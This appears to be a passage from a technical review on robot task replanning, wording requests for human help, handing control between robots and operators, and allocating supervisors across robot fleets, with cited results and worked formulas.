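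Google DeepMind divides the work similarly in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025). An "embodied reasoning" model, trained to understand space, motion and progress, plans the task, instructs a VLA and decides when each step is finished. The paper compares this model with a general one, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in the same role on eight long tasks. The table gives the share of failures by cause.

| Cause of failure | Gemini 2.5 Flash as planner | Embodied-reasoning model as planner |
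|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
| Step ended too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| VLA couldn't complete the step | 13% | 9% |
| Total | 44.5% | 22% |

Most of the improvement came from better plans. Both systems used the same VLA, so it may have failed less often because it received clearer instructions, though the four-point difference could also be due to chance.

*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that a later reasoning model can plan the next step while the robot is moving. Given a video frame, the model correctly chose which of five bands the robot's progress fell in 57.4% of the time. When it had to time an event, such as when to stop pouring, it was off by 0.96 seconds on average. That error is tolerable when a robot is emptying a microwave, but may not be when it is pouring coffee. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced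 a further version in November 2026. Its success rate is 30 to 100% higher than its predecessor's, according to Google figures given in UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*, but the figures don't show how much replanning contributed.

In *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency*, Galanti, Shah and Dao (2026) tested replanning with models they hadn't trained for it. Their system, Pigey, uses a general vision-language model to direct π0.5 and a conventional grasp planner. In one trial, a user asked the robot to put a doll in a cup that already held a computer mouse. The robot took out the mouse first, the same kind of repair as emptying the microwave.

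On LIBERO-PRO, Pigey raised the success rate from 12.8% for π0.5 alone to 53.3%. The loop may not account for all of the improvement, because in simulation Pigey could also grasp and place objects with conventional controllers. On a real arm, Pigey raised the success rate from near zero to over 90% on tasks that mainly required reasoning, but made no difference on simple pick-and-place tasks that π0.5 could already do.

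Even with a stronger planner, the motor policy still limits what a robot can do. In the Galbot team's *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), GPT-6 Astra working with π0.5 completed 48% of a set of RoboDojo manipulation tasks. It used 624.8 million tokens on 50 task instances, or about 12.5 million each.

### How often replanning works, and how long it takes

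A system's overall success rate does not isolate recovery, because it also includes tasks that succeeded at the first attempt. *VLCP* (2026) measures recovery more directly, using a vision-language model that rewrites the robot's control code during the task. In 15 of the episodes with a failed grasp (27.3%), a later rewrite led the robot to pick up the object. The median recovery took three new plans. The version that never replanned recovered in none of its episodes, since it could not change its code.

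*SIMPACT* (2025) updates a simulation to match the real scene after a failure and plans again, up to three times. Replanning rescued three of six failed attempts to tip an object upright and two of two failed attempts to avoid an obstacle. The samples are too small to compare these results with VLCP's, and the tasks differ.

Replanning also takes time. If the robot checks for failure every Δ seconds, and detection and planning take L seconds, the average delay between a failure and the new plan is

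Δ/2 + L

Suppose a check's verdict arrives after a delay, L, of 2 seconds. When a step fails, a robot that checks only at the end of a 20-second step loses 12 seconds on average, and one that checks every 0.2 seconds loses 2.1. But more frequent checks can't reduce L. Gemini Robotics 1.5 found that a slow model's verdict on a moving robot is often out of date by the time it arrives.

The robot can keep moving during L or wait. In *VoLo* (2026), the planner monitors the VLA while the robot moves and chooses between continuing, starting the next step and recovering. If the planner needs more time, it holds the robot still. Stopping has drawbacks. *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations* (2025) reports that replanning interrupts continuous motion and that small position errors can build up between one plan and the next.

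Google's accounts of these pauses differ. Hansen and Xu claim that their model avoids them, but XYZ's *Google zaprezentował nowy model Gemini AI. Stworzony specjalnie dla robotów* reports that Kanishka Rao, a robotics director at Google DeepMind, says robots are still slow because they have to stop and think. According to UA.News, Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs on cloud servers, which adds further delay.

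### False explanations

If a robot hits a plate in the microwave because glare hid it, the planner may wrongly attribute the collision to the door not being open wide enough. The robot then opens the door further, reaches in and hits the plate again. Replanning won't help if the planner keeps producing the same diagnosis.

An imperfect explanation can still be useful. In one variant of REFLECT, GPT-4 explained execution failures from the summary without first checking each sub-goal. Human judges accepted only 46.5% of its explanations, but 60.5% of the new plans worked, compared with 41.9% without any explanation. The planner also received a description of the final scene and the goal, which may have been enough to correct some mistakes.

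One safeguard is to trust direct measurements over the model's interpretation. If Pigey's grasp planner reports success but the gripper sensor detects nothing between the fingers, the software records a failure. The tools also return specific reasons for failure, such as "no grasp found" or "unreachable", so the planner has less to infer. Another safeguard is a written record of what the robot has tried. *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes real runs in which such a record helped the robot reopen its gripper and try again. A version without memory could stay stuck until time ran out. These are individual examples and don't measure how often the robot recovers.

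### Impossible steps

Planners also produce steps that no policy can carry out. Shi and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to choose from a list of commands, but it still output "pick up bermuda triangle". Since the prompt alone is not enough, software has to reject any command that isn't on the list. Pigey applies a similar check to objects, accepting only names that its object detector has returned.

REFLECT's software replaces each proposed step with the executable action closest in meaning. The robot therefore always gets a command it can accept, but that command may not do what the planner intended. For example, a plan to slide a plate aside might become a command to pick it up.

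A list of allowed next steps can also be too short. In an example from *Compiling and Benchmarking Task-State Horizons for Embodied Agents* (2026), a robot fails to put an eraser in a pencil case. It is then allowed only to recover or stop, and after recovering, only to repeat the failed step. This prevents impossible commands, but it also prevents the robot from emptying a full pencil case before trying again.

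Mullen and Manocha added an object filter to a planner, and it sharply reduced unnecessary questions. This is the best evidence that such checks help, but the experiment did not test replanning, and a step that passes the filter can still be too difficult for the arm.

### Plans that never end

If the only free counter space is in front of the microwave, the robot can put the plate there, block the door, and then replan to clear the door by putting the plate back inside. Every step succeeds, so a limit on retries never applies. The robot needs a limit on the whole task, such as Pigey's fixed budget of tool calls or the 15 steps that Huang and colleagues allowed in simulation. It could also compare the scene with earlier ones and stop when the plate returns to the microwave.

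A tight limit on new plans can prevent useful recoveries. VLCP's median recovery took three new plans, so a limit of two would have prevented at least 8 of its 15 recoveries. A generous limit wastes time on tasks that can't succeed, and VLCP's results show that replanning can't save a task that has run out of time.

When it reaches the limit, the robot should put down anything it is holding, stop and ask for help. The Robot Report describes a new Google DeepMind benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, that tests whether a planner can predict that a task is impossible and ask a person when it is uncertain.

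The rule for retries gives a rough idea of when to ask for help. If replanning succeeds 27% of the time, as in VLCP, and handing over to a person takes 3.2 minutes, replanning saves at most 0.27 × 3.2, or about 0.9 minutes on average. A robot that expects to spend longer than that replanning should call a person immediately.

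## Asking a person and handing over control

A request for help is useful only if the person understands what the robot needs and can provide it without much effort. The robot has to choose what kind of help to ask for, word the request, hand over control safely if necessary, and allow for a helper who is slow or wrong.

### Wording the request

In *Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics*, Tellex, Knepper and colleagues (2014) studied how a team of small mobile robots could word requests for help while assembling an IKEA table. Software checked the conditions of each step, such as whether a gripper was holding a table leg. If a condition wasn't met, the software worked out what a person could do to fix it and turned that into a spoken request.

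The simplest way to pick a sentence is to take the one that best fits the desired action. In their model, this favours short sentences, because each extra phrase can only lower the fit. The robot would say "Give me the white leg" even with several white legs in the room. Tellex and colleagues therefore also model how a listener would interpret each sentence. In simplified form, the probability that the listener picks the intended action a\* is

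P(a\* | sentence) = fit(sentence, a\*) / Σ fit(sentence, a)

where the sum covers every action a that the listener might consider. Suppose there are two white legs and the short sentence fits both at 0.9. The listener then has a 0.9/1.8 = 50% chance of picking the right one. "Give me the white leg that is on the black table" might fit the right leg at 0.8 and the other at 0.1, which gives 0.8/0.9 = 89%. The short sentence has the better fit, but the robot should use the long one. The method is called inverse semantics because it runs a model of language understanding backwards.

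In an online test, people looked at a picture of the scene, read a request and chose which of five videos showed the right response.

| Request | Example | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|
| Bare call | "Help me" | 21% |
| Template | "Please hand me part 2" | 47% |
| Best fit | "Give me the white leg" | 52% |
| Listener model | "Give me the white leg that is on the black table" | 64% |
| Written by a person | "Take the table leg that is on the table…" | 94% |

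Guessing would give 20%, so the bare call gave people almost no information. The template would probably have done better with proper object names, since strangers wouldn't understand the part numbers it used. The listener model still scored 30 points below the hand-written requests. For example, many people confused "near the black table" with "under the black table".

In the kitchen, the robot could ask about the two bowls in three ways:

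- "I need help."
- "Which object should I put in the microwave?"
- "Do you want the plastic bowl or the metal bowl in the microwave?"

The first leaves the user to find the problem. The user might answer the second with "the bowl", which gives the robot no new information. The third names the options, as Yuan and colleagues require in the prompt that generates questions for UPS. If the robot knows which bowl it needs but can't reach it, it should request an action, such as "Please hand me the plastic bowl behind the metal one." *Temporal Spatial Inverse Semantics for Robots Communicating with Humans* extends the method to requests that mention where an object was earlier, which could help if someone has since moved the bowl.

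Tellex and colleagues also tested the requests with 16 people who were busy with their own assembly task. Half heard only "Please help me", and the other half heard specific requests from the listener model. The specific requests raised the share of interventions without errors from 57% to 78%. The share that succeeded also rose from 70% to 80%, and the time for help other than handing over parts fell from 33 to 25 seconds, but these two differences could be due to chance.

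When there are too many objects to list, the robot can ask about a property such as colour. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain*, choose the property by how well it separates the objects and how easily a person can answer. A small calculation shows why ease matters. If people answer a yes-or-no question wrongly with probability e, the information gained is

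I = H(answer) − H(e)

where H is the entropy in bits. Suppose there are four equally likely mugs. "Is it one of the larger ones?" splits them evenly, but if people misjudge size 30% of the time, the answer gives only 0.12 bits. "Is it the red one?" singles out just one mug, but with 5% errors it gives 0.56 bits.

### Choosing the kind of help

A spoken answer is enough to tell a robot which bowl to pick, but not to guide a peg into a hole. *REALM* (Hagenow and Shah, 2025) compares four possibilities each time the robot plans a movement: no help, a choice between options, a correction in one direction, and full teleoperation. It estimates how uncertain the robot's motion would still be after each one, and adds a penalty for the person's effort.

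The robot first draws 50 possible motions from a diffusion policy. The software measures their spread with differential entropy, a version of entropy for continuous quantities, and estimates what would remain in each case:

- **No help.** The entropy of the sampled motions as they are.
- **A choice.** The software sorts the motions into groups, one per option, and averages the entropy within the groups. This is low only if the motions form distinct groups.
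- **A correction.** The software finds the direction in which the motions vary most, and assumes that the person controls that direction while the robot controls the others.
- **Teleoperation.** Only the small error of a person using the controller remains.

If h_m is the average entropy left after help m, the value of that help is

V(m) = λ_m × (h_max − h_m) / (h_max − h_min)

Here h_max is the entropy if every action in the training range were equally likely, and h_min is the entropy left after teleoperation. The weight λ_m is lower for help that takes more effort. In the user study, λ_m was 1 for no help, 0.954 for a choice, 0.885 for a correction and 0.862 for teleoperation. The robot requests the help with the highest value.

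The table applies these weights to four invented situations. The share of uncertainty that remains is in brackets, and the best value is in bold.

| Situation | No help | Choice | Correction | Teleoperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One clear motion | **0.98** (2%) | 0.93 (2%) | 0.87 (2%) | 0.86 (0%) |
| Two bowls | 0.70 (30%) | **0.93** (2%) | 0.84 (5%) | 0.86 (0%) |
| Unknown angle of a slot | 0.75 (25%) | 0.78 (18%) | **0.88** (1%) | 0.86 (0%) |
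| Cup could be anywhere | 0.60 (40%) | 0.67 (30%) | 0.71 (20%) | **0.86** (0%) |

With these weights, the robot never asks for anything while its own uncertainty is below 4.6%, because a choice can't score above 0.954.

Hagenow and Shah first checked the estimates in a simulated navigation task where they had built in each kind of uncertainty. The method detected every junction that needed a choice. It was right at 86% of the time steps that needed no help, 81% of those that needed a correction and 87% of those that needed teleoperation. Many of the errors occurred when one kind of uncertainty changed to another.

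Ten people then helped a real arm pick up a workpiece, turn it to fit a holder and drop it in one of two bins. The robot had no camera, so only the person could see where the piece was, how the holder was turned and which bin was right. A comparison system asked for full teleoperation whenever the variance of the policy's actions was too high. Everyone completed the task with both systems. With REALM, they needed significantly less time and input, and they did not report a significantly higher workload despite having three kinds of help to learn. Seven preferred REALM, while the other three liked the comparison system's single mode and the greater control it gave them.

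The study suits the method well because a person could resolve every uncertainty, and the robot needed them to. But if a policy has two good routes, the robot would ask a needless question. Hagenow and Shah acknowledge this, but argue that such a question puts little burden on the person. They also assume that people nearly always give the right input.

Other studies support the idea that partial help can improve a robot's performance a lot. In *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (2026), seven people used a keyboard to adjust the action tokens of π0-FAST while the policy kept responding to the images and the instruction. In a task with a banana and a drawer, success rose from 10.0% to 72.5%, and the median time fell from 74 to 42 seconds. *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (2026) compares a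 rubbish-collecting robot that asks for help after a failure with full autonomy and full teleoperation. The autonomous robot sometimes kept searching for an object without noticing that it had dropped it. On the easiest level, the robot that asked for help did nearly as well as the teleoperated one.

### Policies trained to ask

A robot can also learn to ask as part of its policy. *Ask-to-Clarify* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) joins a two-billion-parameter vision-language model to a diffusion model that produces the motion. When the user says "put the fruit on the plate" and there are several fruits, the vision-language model outputs a marker for "ambiguous" and a question. After the user answers, it writes a complete instruction, such as "Put the apple on the plate", and checks whether the apple is in view. It then outputs a marker that either starts the motion or refuses the task. The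 answer therefore affects the motion only through the rewritten instruction.

To teach the vision-language model to ask questions, Lin and colleagues trained it on dialogues that a larger language model had generated. They then froze it and trained the diffusion model on ten demonstrations of each of eight tasks. When they instead kept training the language part during this second stage, the robot failed every trial.

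On a real arm, Ask-to-Clarify succeeded in 95.0% of fruit trials, 98.3% of pouring trials and 90.0% of block-stacking trials. π0 reached 91.7%, 93.3% and 57.5%, but it received the correct instruction from the start, so the comparison mainly reflects the quality of the motions. In a more direct test, Lin and colleagues paired π0 with a separate 72-billion-parameter vision-language model that asked the questions. This pair completed 25 of 30 tasks when the object was present, and Ask-to-Clarify completed 27. Both refused all 30 tasks when the object was absent. Lin and colleagues do not report the length of the delay.

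The robot in Ask-to-Clarify asks its questions before the arm moves, whereas the one in *CollabVLA* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) can also ask during the task. *CollabVLA* trains a VLA to write a short assessment of the situation, for instance that there are two similar cans and the user's intention is unclear. A classifier then determines whether the robot should ask. If so, the user sees the assessment and replies with a hint, which is added to the VLA's goal before it runs again.

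In simulation, Sun and colleagues compared the full system with a version that couldn't ask questions. Asking questions raised the success rate from 50.8% to 58.5% for picking up objects, from 55.5% to 63.8% for opening and closing drawers, and from 27.0% to 42.5% for stacking. The robot asked 1.9 questions per successful run, compared with 3.6 for a version of π0 that could also ask. On two real arms, it completed an average of 2.5 of the four tasks in each category, slightly more than the 2.3 for π0.

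Asking questions raised the reported time only slightly, from 32 to 36 on a normalised scale. But a language model played the person in the simulation, and it had the details of the task in a hidden script. If a real person took half a minute to answer each question, the 1.9 questions per run would add almost a minute.

To keep the arm from jerking when a hint arrives, CollabVLA averages the new action with earlier predictions for the same moment. Each prediction gets a weight of exp(0.1 × c), where c is its cosine similarity to the new action (−1 for opposite directions). These weights hardly differ, so if one earlier prediction points to the metal bowl on the left and the new one to the plastic bowl on the right, the new one gets only 55% of the total weight and the two nearly cancel. Discarding the old predictions when an answer changes the target would be safer.

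Work from 2026 suggests that the robot should also rewrite clear answers before passing them to the policy. *The Human–VLA Communication Gap* (2026) gives an example of a policy that fails on a natural request but succeeds when the instruction names the white mug and the bin. *VLA Grounder* (2026) trains a model to rewrite commands, so that "pick up the cucumber" becomes "pick up the green cucumber". On a real arm, the gripper reached the right object in 38 of 50 trials with rewriting, up from 26 without it.

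The helper can also be a larger model. *Make π0.5 Learn to Call Astra for Reliable Robot Manipulation* (2026) trains π0.5 to call GPT-6 Astra when it runs into trouble. On LIBERO's long tasks, π0.5 called Astra in 62% of episodes. On a set of easier tasks with varied objects, it called in 38%, although it could have finished the task without help in about 96% of the states where it first called. Unnecessary calls use extra computation when the helper is a model, and they would soon annoy a human helper.

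### Handing over and taking back

Before a person takes control, the robot has to stop safely, and it can't rely on the policy to do so. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) tests six versions of VLA policies in simulation with empty, meaningless and impossible instructions. Adding "if no task is given do not move" stopped none of them. A separate check held the robot still if the first action chunk was nearly the same as the one for an empty instruction, and this worked for inputs without a task on five of the six. Ordinary control software should therefore block the policy's commands while the robot waits for an answer. Sometimes the robot should make a safe movement before it freezes, such as tipping the jug back if it is pouring milk.

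A person asked to help needs to know what happened and what to do. Some older assembly robots replayed a video of the moments before the failure. Hagenow and Shah use coloured lights near the gripper: green for teleoperation, yellow for a correction, red for a choice and white when the robot needs no help. Their participants couldn't see the two paths they were choosing between and had to remember that the buttons meant left and right. Drawing both paths on a camera image would make the choice clearer.

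A remote operator also needs to receive images promptly. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) reports that delays encourage operators to over-correct, because the scene may already have changed by the time they see it. If the arm moves at 10 centimetres a second and the image is 0.3 seconds old, the gripper is 3 centimetres ahead of where it appears.

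Taking control can make the arm jump. If the system copies the position of the operator's hand directly, and the hand is 10 centimetres to the right of where the gripper would be, the arm will lurch 10 centimetres to the right. One way to prevent this is to copy only the hand's movement since the takeover at time t₀:

x_target(t) = x_robot(t₀) + x_hand(t) − x_hand(t₀)

At t₀ the two hand terms cancel, so the arm starts from its current position. Starting this way is harder with a robot hand that has several fingers. In *Hand-in-the-Loop* (2026), two methods based on relative movement tended to drift, misalign the fingertips and put the hand in awkward postures. The paper's own method reduced failed grasps, although operators sometimes needed a short time to adapt before they could press a drill's trigger precisely.

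Frequent switching is also tiring, so Hagenow and Shah start teleoperation only after several estimates in a row have shown a need for it. Their participants chose when to return control by pressing a button, which flashed to show that the robot was confident again.

Ingelhag, Munkeby and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training*, let an operator take over from a running policy, steer the robot back to a good state and return control. They identify bad states using the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a state is from the average of the data, relative to how much the data vary in that direction. The same measure could tell the operator when the robot is back in a familiar state. Before the policy resumes, the controller should delete any remaining actions planned before the takeover and take new images, since the operator may have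 moved objects.

### Absent, slow and mistaken helpers

Tellex and colleagues' robots waited up to 60 seconds for help and then moved on to another part of the table. People fulfilled 76 of the robots' 102 requests in time, even though they were in the same room and had agreed to help.

The earlier rule for asking, p > q/C + r, assumes that someone answers. Let a be the probability that an answer arrives in time, and T the cost of waiting in vain. If the robot then acts alone, it should ask only when

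p > q/C + r + ((1 − a)/a) × T/C

In the earlier example, a failure wasted ten minutes and the threshold was 7%. If the robot waits up to a minute and gets an answer 75% of the time, the threshold rises to about 10%. If it gets an answer 20% of the time, the threshold is 47%. When the danger is a metal bowl in the microwave and nobody answers during the wait, the robot should put the bowl down and leave the food cold rather than act alone.

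A robot in a public building may not know who will be there. Stephanie Rosenthal, Joydeep Biswas and Manuela Veloso worked on CoBot, an office robot at Carnegie Mellon University that has no arms and relies on people in the building for jobs such as pressing lift buttons. In *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots* (2011), Rosenthal, Veloso and Anind Dey treat people's accuracy and availability as things the robot has to learn. Going to a nearby office is a poor choice if it is usually empty, and so is asking a helpful visitor who doesn't know the building.

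Tellex and colleagues similarly suggest that robots should send some requests to untrained users and others to experts. In their study, the experimenters had to step in 19 times to prevent possible damage to the robots. Handing parts to a robot remained difficult even after practice, so they propose asking people to put the part on the floor nearby instead. Some participants replied to requests with questions, which the robots couldn't answer.

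The robot should weigh an answer against what it already knows. Suppose it puts the chance that the user wants the metal bowl in the microwave at 5%, and people pick the wrong option 5% of the time. If the user says "metal", the chance that they mean it is

(0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 50%

A robot that is about to microwave a metal bowl should check with the person first, for example by saying, "That bowl is metal and could damage the microwave. Did you mean the plastic one?"

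Some helpers approve whatever the robot proposes. If the proposal is right 80% of the time and a person always says yes, the approval adds no information. If the person says yes automatically half the time and otherwise judges correctly, an approved proposal is right 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5), or 89%, of the time. Neither Tellex and colleagues nor Hagenow and Shah measured how often people approve automatically. A question that makes the user name a bowl is harder to answer without thinking than "Shall I go ahead?", though people may still pick the first option out of habit. An engineer can measure automatic approval by having the robot occasionally propose a harmless wrong step, such as opening the wrong drawer, and counting how many people object.

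## Balancing autonomy against interruptions

Even a well-worded request interrupts someone. If a robot considers each question separately and asks whenever one seems worth the interruption, the questions can take up most of a person's day, especially if that person looks after several robots. An engineer therefore has to measure how much help the robots use and limit it.

### Measuring human effort

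The help rate per step is the share of steps in which the robot asks a person for help, and the help rate per trial is the share of trials with at least one request. The two can differ widely, as in Ren and colleagues' sorting experiment, where the robot asked in 58% of steps but 92% of trials. Neither rate measures how long the help took, so engineers also need minutes of human time per robot hour and interruptions per hour.

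Suppose a robot attempts ten tasks of 12 steps each in an hour. With one setting, it asks one question in each of 12 steps, spread over eight tasks, and a person takes 15 seconds to answer each one. With another setting, it hands over control once, for six minutes. The last row of the table assumes that the person also loses a minute getting back to their own work after each interruption.

| Measure | 12 short questions | One long takeover |
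|---|---|---|
| Help rate per step | 10% | 0.8% |
| Help rate per trial | 80% | 10% |
| Interruptions per hour | 12 | 1 |
| Human minutes per robot hour | 3 | 6 |
| The same, with a minute lost per interruption | 15 | 7 |

The takeover uses twice as much human time as the questions, but less than half as much when the minutes lost to interruptions are included. The two settings take the same amount of human time if each interruption wastes about 16 seconds.

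Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, write the burden on the supervisor as

B = L × C + D

where C is the number of times control changes hands in either direction, L is the time each change takes, and D is the time the person spends in control. In their example, a person who takes over ten times for two actions each has a burden of 20L + 20, while one who takes over twice for ten actions each has a burden of 4L + 20. If a change of control takes as long as five actions, the burdens are 120 and 40.

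For a group of robots, Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, propose a measure called return on human effort:

return = (M/N) × R / (1 + H)

Here N is the number of robots, M the number of people, R the robots' total reward (for instance, the number of completed tasks) and H the total time people spend helping. The 1 prevents division by zero when nobody helps. If the robot in the example completes all ten tasks with either setting, its return is 10/4 = 2.5 with the questions and 10/7 ≈ 1.4 with the takeover. The questions score higher because the measure ignores the time lost in switching.

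A high return can also hide poor performance. In one simulation, a version that hardly ever asked for help had the best return early on but completed very few tasks. Engineers should therefore report the number of completed tasks alongside the return.

### Fewer and longer takeovers

LazyDAgger is a robot-gated method, meaning that the robot decides when an intervention begins. In human-gated methods such as HG-DAgger, the supervisor decides.

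LazyDAgger improves on SafeDAgger, an earlier robot-gated method that trains a classifier to predict whether the robot's next action would differ too much from the one a person would choose. If the classifier predicts that it would, the person takes over. The robot gets control back as soon as the classifier predicts agreement, which can happen after one or two actions. If the robot is still near the difficult spot, it soon needs help again.

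LazyDAgger changes the rule for handing control back. While the person is steering, the software can compare their actions directly with the policy's, so it no longer has to predict how much they differ. It can also require closer agreement to return control than to carry on without help. This keeps control from switching back and forth, just as a thermostat avoids constant switching by turning the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20. During training, LazyDAgger also adds noise to the person's actions to show the policy a wider range of situations.

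Hoque and colleagues tested the idea on a real robot arm that had to smooth a crumpled cloth, align its corners and fold it into a triangle. The policy didn't learn during these trials. The table gives totals over ten trials per method.

| Method | Successes | Changes of control | Human actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 0 | – | – |
| SafeDAgger's rule | 2 | 53 | 34 |
| LazyDAgger's rule | 8 | 21 | 43 |

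LazyDAgger's rule needed nine more human actions but 32 fewer changes of control, so its burden was lower whenever a change took more than about 0.28 times as long as an action. The thresholds for asking for help and for handing back control were equal in these trials, so the improvement came from measuring the disagreement instead of predicting it. In both failed trials, the robot didn't ask for help when it should have, which a better rule for handing back control can't fix.

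### Asking within a budget

An engineer using LazyDAgger has to find its thresholds by trial and error, and every trial takes up a supervisor's time. Its successor, *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), sets the thresholds from a budget. The engineer chooses α, the share of steps at which the robot may ask for help.

The robot computes two scores at each step. Novelty is the variance of the actions proposed by five copies of the policy. Risk is 1 − Q(s, a), where Q is roughly the probability that the robot will complete the task from state s after action a. The robot asks for help if either score is above its threshold. Risk matters because a familiar state can still be difficult, for example when a ring is wedged against the side of a peg.

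A share α of the robot's past scores lies above each threshold. With a budget α of 1% and 5,000 past states, each threshold lies just below the 50 highest scores for novelty or risk. The software recalculates both thresholds after every episode. Since either score can trigger a request, the robot may use up to twice its budget. In a simulated task where the robot threads a ring over a peg, Hoque and colleagues report request rates of 1.15% for novelty and 0.79% for risk. An engineer who wants a total of 1% could give each score a budget of 0.5%.

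The budget limits the number of requests but not their length. The robot takes back control only when its actions agree with the person's and its risk score is below the median of its past scores, which is a strict condition. Over all of training on the ring task, ThriftyDAgger made 84 requests and LazyDAgger made 82, but the person controlled the robot for about 4,150 steps with ThriftyDAgger and only about 1,000 with LazyDAgger.

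ThriftyDAgger's policy then succeeded without help in 73 of 100 trials, compared with 48 for LazyDAgger and 57 for HG-DAgger. Some of that lead may come from the extra human data. When a person was available to help after training, ThriftyDAgger and HG-DAgger each completed all 20 trials, while LazyDAgger completed 11. These assisted trials are better evidence than the unassisted ones that ThriftyDAgger asks for help at the right moments.

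### How people experienced the interruptions

Ten people then supervised three simulated robots at once, each doing the ring task. With the robot-gated methods, they played a memory card game until a chime signaled that a robot needed help. With HG-DAgger, they watched all three robots instead. The table gives averages per session, and the minutes per robot hour are calculated from the recorded times.

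| Method | Interventions | Minutes steering per robot hour | Tasks completed | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 13.4 | 5.1 | – |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 14.6 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 13.6 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 11.7 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger needed almost the same amount of steering, but SafeDAgger interrupted people more than twice as often. In a survey afterwards, participants rated SafeDAgger as more frustrating and mentally demanding. They said it kept asking for help in very similar situations and left them little time for the game. Measuring only the minutes of human time would not have shown most of this difference.

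HG-DAgger got similarly poor ratings because people found it hard to keep track of three robots. Its figure of 13.4 minutes also excludes the time spent watching the robots, which is 20 minutes per robot hour when one person watches all three continuously.

ThriftyDAgger did best on every measure in the table, but the methods weren't set to interrupt equally often. SafeDAgger used its originally recommended threshold, which marks about 20% of states as unsafe, while ThriftyDAgger had a target of 1%. Some of SafeDAgger's extra interruptions could therefore come from that threshold. The sessions also lasted only 10 to 13 minutes, too short to show how people cope with interruptions over a whole shift.

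### Choosing which robot to help

In that study, robots that needed help joined a queue, and people served them in order of arrival. This works badly if the first robot has merely paused and the second is about to drop something. Fleet-DAgger instead gives every robot a priority score at each time step and assigns people as follows:

1. A person who has just started helping a robot stays with it for a minimum time.
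2. After that, they stay only if the robot still has a high priority.
3. Anyone who is free goes to the unassisted robot with the highest score.
4. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if someone is free.

The version that Hoque and colleagues recommend gives priority to robots that can't continue without a physical reset, then to those with high uncertainty, then to those at risk of needing a reset. Early in training, it leaves stuck robots where they are, because the policy is still so poor that they would soon get stuck again, and people can teach it more by steering the others.

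The simulations had 100 robots and ten supervisors, with trained policies playing the supervisors instead of people. The tasks were walking on two legs, walking on four legs and turning a cube in a robot hand. The recommended version had the highest return on human effort in all three, up to 8.8 times that of the alternatives.

However, the best allocation for completing tasks may not be the best for learning. In the cube task, the policy trained under that allocation later completed about 6,030 turns without anyone steering, while a policy trained with randomly assigned supervisors completed 7,360.

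Hoque and colleagues also varied the number of supervisors from 1 to 50. On the two walking tasks, more supervisors led to more successes, but 50 achieved hardly more than 25, and the return on human effort was highest with ten. A single supervisor did nothing but reset robots and still couldn't keep up with the failures.

In a smaller test, two of the researchers supervised four real arms that pushed a cube to a target. The recommended version was again best, but only by a small margin. One reason may be that people choose at random between equally good pushes, so the policy seems uncertain where it needs no help.

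*IIFL* (Datta, Hoque and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem with a policy that can represent several good actions at once. It trains two copies of the policy and compares their whole distributions of actions, much as Römer and colleagues do for flow policies. In a simulated cube-stacking task, where ten software supervisors followed four different policies, this method completed an average of 26.7 tasks, compared with 7.0 for the earlier method. A version with the new policy but randomly assigned supervisors completed none, so choosing which robots to help was essential.

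Software can also learn priorities from the operator, as Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019), in *Scaled Autonomy*, propose. The operator first manages four robots and freely chooses which one to steer. The software learns a score φ for a robot's state s, on the assumption that the operator picks robot i with probability

P(i) = e^φ(sᵢ) / Σ e^φ(sⱼ)

where the sum covers all the robots. If four robots have scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, the operator picks them with probabilities of about 61%, 22%, 8% and 8%. With 12 robots, the software computes every score and switches the operator to the robot with the highest.

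This model treats each choice as a comparison. A simpler classifier would learn to label every robot the operator passed over as needing no help, even though one may have been the second most urgent. In simulations, the comparison model matched the simulated operator's choice 79% of the time, compared with 32% for the classifier.

Twelve people then managed 12 simulated robots in a video game, and the group of robots performed significantly better when the software chose which robot to guide. On a seven-point scale, participants rated how easy the robots were to guide at 4.50 with the software and 2.92 without it. In a pilot test, the software had only highlighted a suggested robot, which tended to confuse people. The software can at best match the operator's judgement, so it also copies any bad habits. It reassigned the operator every 15 time steps, so it suits someone whose only job is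 supervising robots.

### How many robots one person can support

Suppose each robot needs help every 20 minutes on average, and helping takes an average of one minute. An operator with ten robots gets one request every two minutes and is busy half the time. If requests arrive at random, some come while the operator is still helping another robot and have to wait.

Let N be the number of robots, T the average time between one robot's requests and h the average time to deal with one. The share of time the operator is busy, ρ, and the average wait, W, are

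ρ = N × h / T and W = ρ × h / (1 − ρ)

Increasing the number of robots by 60%, from ten to 16, raises ρ from 0.5 to 0.8 and quadruples the wait from one minute to four. With 20 robots, the operator can never catch up.

The formula makes several simplifying assumptions:

- **Waiting robots keep sending requests.** A stopped robot normally sends no new ones. With this correction, the waits drop to about 0.6 minutes for ten robots and 1.6 for 16.
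- **The time to help varies a lot.** The formula assumes many short requests and a few long ones. If each request took exactly one minute, the waits would be half as long.
- **Switching takes no time.** If the operator needs an extra half minute to understand each new scene, h becomes 1.5. The wait with ten robots then rises from one minute to 4.5, and 14 robots are already too many.
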